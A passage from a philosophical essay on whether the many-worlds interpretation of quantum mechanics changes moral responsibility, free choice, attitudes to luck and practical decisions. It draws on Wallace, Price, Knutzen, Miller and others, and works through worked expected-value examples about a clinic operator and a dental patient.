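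Parfit's followers can reply that blame doesn't need identity in this strict sense. It may require only memories, character and intentions, which each successor inherits from the driver. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) makes a similar case without relying on many-worlds. It argues that even if nobody is the same agent over time, a person can still be complicit in past acts, open to criticism for them or liable for them, much as one person can share responsibility for what another did. Effingham adds that his assumption about splitting fits several theories of identity. On David Lewis's account, for instance, two people were at the wheel before the branching, and both ran the light, but only one would go on to kill someone.

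The comparison with a twin is misleading here because Qureshi-Hurst's twin never decided to push anyone, while each of the driver's successors comes from someone who decided to run a red light. Carroll's comparison of successors with identical twins has the same limit, since twins develop from a single zygote, which makes no decisions they could be blamed for.

Qureshi Hurst's (2025) own solution, in *Many Worlds and Narratives of Personal Identity*, is that a self is a story people build from their memories, desires, relationships and life in a body, and that this story can continue through branching. Both successors could then truthfully say that they ran the light. But in the Aeon essay she calls such identity subjective and says that she decides who she is. That seems too generous to wrongdoers. Effingham describes a criminal called Shannon who pays a surgeon to erase all her memories.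 The person who wakes up could honestly tell a life story with no crime in it. Effingham thinks it natural to hold her to account anyway, at least for those who don't base identity on psychology. Followers of Parfit who rely mainly on memory have trouble with this case too.

### Free choice on every branch

Qureshi-Hurst's other worry is that many-worlds is deterministic. Nobody would blame her for pushing her grandmother if someone held a gun to her head, and she thinks it may be just as unfair to blame her for what the laws of physics made her do. Compatibilists, who believe that people can be free even if physics determines their actions, distinguish the two cases because a gunman makes her act against her wishes, while the laws of physics produce the push through her own anger and decision.

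The physicist Nicolas Gisin objected that if all our possible choices happen, we have no freedom. Stoica (2022), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, replies that they don't all happen. He describes Alice's decision about what to drink as

a (wants coffee, drinks coffee) + b (wants tea, drinks tea).

If Alice wants only coffee, b is zero and no successor chooses tea. If she is torn, she may have successors who choose each drink, but each acts on a wish Alice already had. Stoica leaves moral responsibility aside and admits that he doesn't know what free will is, but his reply fits Wallace's view that reasoned decisions mostly don't branch. If Qureshi-Hurst would never consider pushing her grandmother, we needn't suppose there is a branch on which she decides to.

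The case is harder if she is so angry that quantum events in her brain determine whether she pushes, and she does so in branches with a total weight of 0.3. The successor who pushed and the successor who held back were the same person a second earlier. Luck has now affected the choice itself, and unlike the driver's successors, these two share no earlier wrong decision. We might blame both for letting their temper get so bad, but only one for the push. The same difficulty would arise in a single world if chance events in the brain determined the decision, so branching doesn't cause it.

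Price raises a problem that doesn't depend on determinism. Whenever people form an intention, there is a small chance that something will thwart it. In many-worlds, a driver who decides to stop at the light therefore has some successors who stop and some who don't because their foot slips off the brake. A driver who decides to run the light also has successors who do both, because the engine stalls on a few branches. Price asks how anyone can make an effective choice if both outcomes happen either way, and he suspects that this leads to a new kind of argument for fatalism.

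In a single deterministic world where the brakes work, the driver's decision settles whether the car stops, even if something earlier settled the decision. In many-worlds, the decision might only raise the weight of the branches on which the car stops from 0.0001 to 0.9999. This is a worse threat than determinism for someone who doubts, as Price does, that weight gives us a reason to care more about some branches. For someone who lets weights guide their choices, deciding to stop is about as effective as it would be in a single world, where the driver's foot could also slip.

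Blame is easier to defend than choice, because we can blame people for what they decide and try to do, and they decide before anything slips. The successor who meant to stop but rolled through the light is like the person who slips in Qureshi-Hurst's banana-skin example.

### How to feel about luck

Jonah Wilberg thinks many-worlds should change how we feel about luck but not what we decide. In a series of forum posts that includes *Misfortune and Many Worlds*, he suggests that someone who suffers an unlikely misfortune can take comfort in knowing that what they value is unharmed in most other worlds. People with unlikely good fortune can think about less lucky branches, as the Stoics imagined losing what they had. People who regret having to give up one of two good options can remember that a counterpart may be enjoying the one they gave up. He presents these as virtues, or good habits of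 thought and feeling, and thinks consequentialists could value them too.

It is consistent to think about better branches when things go badly and worse ones when they go well, even if it may look too convenient. Both habits move a person's feelings towards what happened across most of the branch weight. They may also affect decisions, though. A driver who often thinks about the pedestrian on the fatal branch will probably slow down. Wilberg could reply that this driver is only giving the risk the importance it already deserved.

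The consolation is less attractive for someone who has done wrong. A driver who has killed a pedestrian could think that the pedestrian is alive on branches with 99.9% of the weight, but saying so to the family would be grotesque. The consolation also does little to relieve regret about the decision itself. Qureshi-Hurst let a quantum device choose for her, so she can imagine another version of herself in the job she turned down. But if Wallace is right about reasoned decisions, a driver who deliberately ran a red light ran it on nearly every branch that followed from that moment, including those where nobody got hurt.

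## Whether believing in many worlds should change what anyone does

A driver who comes to believe in many-worlds already has rules about speeding, drinking and red lights. People made those rules assuming a single world, in which a drive either kills somebody or doesn't. To keep using them, the driver has to decide what a "small chance" of an accident means when the accident happens on some branch, and whether the reasons for the rules still hold.

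### Probability all along

Wallace thinks the rules can mostly stay as they are. On his view, the driver has only learned what the word "chance" refers to. He told Wiblin and Harris that if Everett's theory is true, it has always been true. When people considered the probability of an accident, they were considering a fraction of the branches without knowing it, much as people who asked for water before modern chemistry were asking for H₂O.

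He compared this to the discovery that the stars are other suns. In the long run that changed how people thought about life, and he accepted that Everett's theory might do the same. But the discovery didn't make it any less wrong to cheat on a partner or to refuse to give money to save a starving child.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion from "It all adds up to normality," a slogan known as Egan's law after the novelist Greg Egan. For example, apples kept falling when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's. Yudkowsky thinks people should almost always make the same decision whether something has a 90% probability or happens in nine worlds out of ten. He allows a few exceptions. *Ethics in Many Worlds* quotes one, that average utilitarianism becomes more attractive because there are already plenty of people, but rejects this reason.

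Egan's law is hard to dispute as a demand on physics, because a new theory has to predict what people have already observed. It is less reliable as advice about ethics, because a discovery can fit every past observation and still reveal victims nobody had counted. When doctors learned that germs on their hands were infecting patients, they had a reason to start washing, even though the germs had always been there.

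Whether branching is more like the stars or the germs depends on why people accepted the risks of driving. Perhaps they accepted a certain rate of road deaths in return for being able to travel. Everett's theory predicts the same rate on branches with nearly all the weight, so that reason still holds. But some drivers may have thought, as Price says people in a single world do, that there would probably be no victim. That reason fails under Everett's theory because there is a victim on some branch, even if "probably" referred to branch weight the whole time.

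### Where the rules come from

Wallace said the answer depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are based on. On a naturalistic view, ethics is a product of how it developed, and nobody can justify it from the outside. If Everett is right, ethics developed in a branching universe and already suits one. Wallace accepted that people who try to work out from first principles what a virtuous person would do might have to change their ethics completely if they learned that they had been badly wrong about the world.

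How much a believer in many worlds would have to change depends on their moral principles. Someone who maximises expected utility can act as before, provided they treat branch weights as probabilities. Someone who refuses to do anything they know will kill a person has to stop driving or revise that rule, because their driving will kill someone on some branch. Someone who believes that everyone's suffering matters equally has to decide whether the suffering of a pedestrian on a very low-weight branch counts in full. Price and Greaves disagree about this.

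The naturalistic view doesn't fully settle the question either, because existing ethics includes the habit of changing rules when people discover new victims, as doctors did when they started washing their hands. A naturalist still has to ask whether people on other branches are victims of that kind.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a mechanical way to carry a goal from one model of the world to another. An artificial agent might need this if its programmers define its goal using one model and it later adopts a better one. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and the agent might then switch to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

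De Blanc's method matches each state of the new model with states of the old one and gives each match a probability. A program searches in both directions for the matches that let each model most accurately predict the other's behaviour and the agent's observations. The value of a new state is the average value of its matches. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and then learns that there are five. The program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

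He didn't work out the quantum case, and his method covers only models with a finite number of states. But suppose the clinic's operator tried something like it. In the old model, the bystander either lives, which is worth 1, or dies, which is worth 0. In the new model, running the machine leads to a state that contains both results, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001. If the operator matched the new state to the old ones in the way that predicts best, the match would probably follow the weights, and running the machine would still be worth 0.999. An operator who cares whether there is a victim at all might instead match the new state entirely with the old death, making it worth 0.

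The old goal doesn't determine which is right, because in the old model the bystander never both lived and died. De Blanc's method supports following the weights only because it is designed to preserve predictions. Kent argues that testing theories and guiding choices are separate roles. His argument applies here too, since the best match for prediction may not be the best match for value.

### If everything happens anyway

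Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that many-worlds makes ethics pointless. Pruss, for example, thinks that if everything happens whatever anyone does, preventing an evil only changes which branch a person is on. He makes a possible exception for a less prominent version of the theory, in which infinitely many minds share each body and each mind follows only one branch. On that version, people might have some control over which branch they themselves end up on.

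Philosophers had already debated this question about modal realism, David Lewis's view that every possible world exists and is as real as ours. Robert Adams asked in 1974 what is wrong with bringing about evils that will happen in another world if they don't happen in this one. In 2003, Mark Heller used the same thought to argue that modal realism is false.

The philosopher Max Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, describes Heller's main example. Roz sees a child drowning on Earth, and Lisa sees another child drowning on a distant planet. Each woman's decision depends on an electron in her brain, and the laws of nature guarantee that the two electrons end up in opposite states, so exactly one child will be saved, whatever Roz does. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear obligation to save the child in front of her. He thinks modal realism puts everyone in this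 position, because a counterpart in some other world always does what they don't. He rejects modal realism because people plainly must save drowning children.

Lewis replied to Adams that it is futile to want the whole collection of worlds to be different, because it couldn't have been different. He held that people want things for themselves, and said of evils in other worlds that "they aren't your evils". Cresswell finds this a little like the claim that we are responsible only for our own poor and not for people in other countries. He prefers to say that, for a modal realist, "my counterpart saves the child" means only that I could have saved the child, which is why I am to blame if I don't.

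Neither reply fits Everett's theory well. Lewis's worlds can't affect one another, so Roz never causes a death in another world, whereas the clinic's operator does cause the death on the fatal branches. Everett's theory is also a hypothesis about what the universe actually contains, not just an account of what could have happened, and Cresswell accepts that modal realism would have the moral consequences Heller describes if it were such a hypothesis.

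### What a decision changes

The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen raises a similar problem for an infinite universe in *Every History*, and lists Everett's theory among the models it covers. If space goes on forever and is full of matter, every physically possible history of finite size happens somewhere. Suppose a woman called Ayumi needs help, and duplicates of a certain passer-by help duplicates of her two-thirds of the time. Knutzen says that physical laws determine that proportion and that nothing the passer-by does here can change it. People can make a local difference, but they could make a global difference only by changing the proportions.

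In Everett's theory, people's decisions can change the proportions, if Wallace is right that reasoned decisions mostly don't branch. Suppose Ayumi gets help on branches with 0.999 of the weight that follows if the passer-by decides to help, but only 0.001 if the passer-by decides to walk on. The passer-by's present branch may be a tiny part of the whole quantum state, but the decision affects what happens on 0.998 of that part. In an infinite space, by contrast, one more act of help doesn't change the proportion, because there are infinitely many cases.

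Knutzen's conclusion is closer to the truth for decisions that depend on quantum chance, because then both results occur with weights that the state of the brain has already set. Knutzen tests whether a person makes a difference by asking how things would have gone if they had acted otherwise. By this test the passer-by makes a difference, even though the Schrödinger equation sets all the weights in advance, because the weights would have been different if the passer-by had decided otherwise.

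Pruss's argument therefore works only if weight has no value. Anyone who thinks harm on more of the weight is worse than harm on less can answer him, even if they don't think it is proportionally worse, so Buchak's cautious agent can reply as well as Wallace can. Price has more trouble, since Outcome Egalitarianism gives people almost no guidance about what to do. This doesn't prove that weight has value, but it is a serious drawback of denying it.

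Knutzen rejects nihilism for a different reason. He thinks it is much more likely that an argument that nothing we do matters contains a mistake than that our reasons to help people are illusory. He proposes reading "promote value" as "promote value around here". He adds that many reasons don't depend on improving the universe. The passer-by owes Ayumi help because she is a person who needs it, and a father who hears his daughter crying goes to comfort her without thinking about her duplicates.

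In Everett's theory, "around here" would most naturally mean all the branches that follow from the choice. The operator could then ignore branches that split off last year, but not those where the machine kills the bystander.

### Whether a duty can refute a theory

Branching might also create new duties. Kristie Miller's *Morality in a branching universe* (2006) examines a model by Storrs McCall in which the past is the trunk of a tree and the possible futures are its branches, all equally real. As time passes, one branch joins the trunk and the others drop off, and the people on them cease to exist.

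In Miller's example, Molly could conceive a child called Sally, who is already living her life on some of the future branches. If Molly decides against it, those branches drop off and Sally vanishes. Miller thinks this would be wrong for the same kind of reason as Molly letting her friend Jimmy drown, though perhaps not as wrong. Unlike Jimmy, Sally would leave no frustrated plans, since it would no longer be true that she had ever lived. Miller, however, compares this to pressing a button that erases a whole universe, including its past. The inhabitants would then never have had any plans, but that wouldn't make pressing the button any better. Miller concludes that if McCall's model is right, people have a duty to have children.

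Everett's theory doesn't have this consequence, because its branches don't disappear. If Molly decides not to have a child, nobody disappears from any branch. She may still wonder whether it would be good to create a happy person, but that question arises even if there is only one world.

Miller also asks the more general question of what to do when a theory of the world conflicts with a firm moral belief. People could reject the theory, give up the belief, or weigh one against the other, and she doesn't choose between these. The blog post *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (2024) criticizes philosophers for inferring how the world is from how people ought to act, and its first example is Heller's argument.

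Wallace has a similar complaint about philosophers who reject quantum mechanics as it stands because it conflicts with their views about knowledge or metaphysics. He says that someone whose view of the passage of time contradicts special relativity could consistently reject relativity, but that science doesn't normally work like that. He would rather assume there is a quantum multiverse and find out which philosophical assumptions have to change.

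Moral intuition seems an especially weak reason to reject a physical theory. If many-worlds is true, our ancestors raised children on branches that looked just like a single world, so people would feel obliged to save drowning children whether or not the theory is true. That feeling is no evidence either way. If many-worlds seems to imply that it is acceptable to let children drown, the argument for that conclusion is probably flawed.

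### Choosing without knowing which interpretation is true

An objection about evidence is different, because a theory that undermines its own experimental support is in serious trouble. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that many-worlds can't account for the Born rule in any of the three ways they consider possible. Its proponents can't add the rule as a physical axiom, because branches emerge from the basic physics and aren't part of it. They can't deduce the rule without already assuming some notion of probability. And they can't infer it from experience, because that requires nature to be uniform, and almost any pattern of results occurs on some branch.

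Adlam and Barandes compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. There is no 43% probability of anything until somebody picks a marble, and in many-worlds nothing picks a branch. If they are right, physicists should abandon the interpretation, but Wallace, writing in the same year, thinks no other interpretation makes sense of current physics.

With experts this far apart, most people should be unsure. Suppose the clinic's operator gives many-worlds a credence of 10%, which is close to its share in the recent surveys of physicists. The operator counts one person's relief as 1 and the bystander's death as −2 million. In a single world, running the machine is better than leaving it off by

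10,000 − (0.001 × 2 million) = 8,000.

With a credence of 10%, the overall value is 0.9 × 8,000 plus 0.1 × the value if many-worlds is true:

| What the operator thinks follows from many-worlds | Value of running the machine if it is true | Overall value at 10% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights work just like probabilities | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| The death counts twice as much | 6,000 | 7,800 |
| The death counts 100 times as much | −190,000 | −11,800 |
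| Nothing anyone does matters | 0 | 7,200 |

The operator's credence in many-worlds matters only if many-worlds would reverse the choice. If branch weights work just like probabilities, the credence makes no difference. If the death counts twice as much under many-worlds, running the machine is worth less but still better than leaving it off, so no credence could change the decision. If it counts 100 times as much, the operator should leave the machine off at any credence above about 4%.

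The operator may be unsure about the ethics as well as the physics. If they are only 50% confident that the death would count 100 times as much under many-worlds, and otherwise treat weights as probabilities, the overall value is 0.95 × 8,000 − 0.05 × 190,000 = −1,900. They should still leave the machine off, but the margin is small.

Pruss's argument, by contrast, needn't affect what anyone does, even someone who is almost convinced by it. If nothing matters in many-worlds, the operator's choice can matter only if there is one world, so they should choose as if there is. Miller considers a similar reply to another problem with McCall's model. In that model, most branches drop off, so people should think they are probably on a doomed one and might as well do whatever they enjoy. The reply is that if their choices matter only on the branch that survives, they should act as though they are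 on it.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

With branch counting, a much smaller credence can decide what someone should do. The dental patient saves half an hour by waiting ten days if there is one world, but loses almost 5 billion hours if worlds split into ten every day and every patient counts fully. The patient should therefore go today unless their credence in this picture is below about 1 in 10 billion. If the equipment takes twenty days to arrive, the threshold drops to 1 in 10²⁰.

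*Ethics in Many Worlds* says that the stakes favour the many-worlds option unless a person's credence in it is "stupidly small", and compares this to Pascal's wager and Pascal's Mugging. It adds that the problem also affects people who aren't committed consequentialists. If they give the total of good and bad consequences even a little importance, numbers this large may outweigh everything else they care about.

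Wallace's argument that branches have no definite number helps the patient less than one might expect, because even a one in a million chance that the counting picture is right is ten thousand times the limit for a ten-day wait. The patient could ignore the possibility because it is so unlikely. That seems fairly reasonable here, since the one in a million figure is as much of a guess as the probability Pascal gives to the mugger's claim.

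The large numbers can also favor waiting. If 10 billion worlds exist all along and only diverge later, waiting saves 5 billion hours. For a patient who thinks splitting and diverging are equally likely, the gain and the loss almost cancel. But if they think splitting is even slightly more likely, they should hurry to the dentist, and if they lean the other way, they should wait. Wallace doubts there is a fact about which picture is correct, because both might describe the same reality. If so, the patient would be choosing when to see the dentist by comparing their confidence in two descriptions of the same thing.
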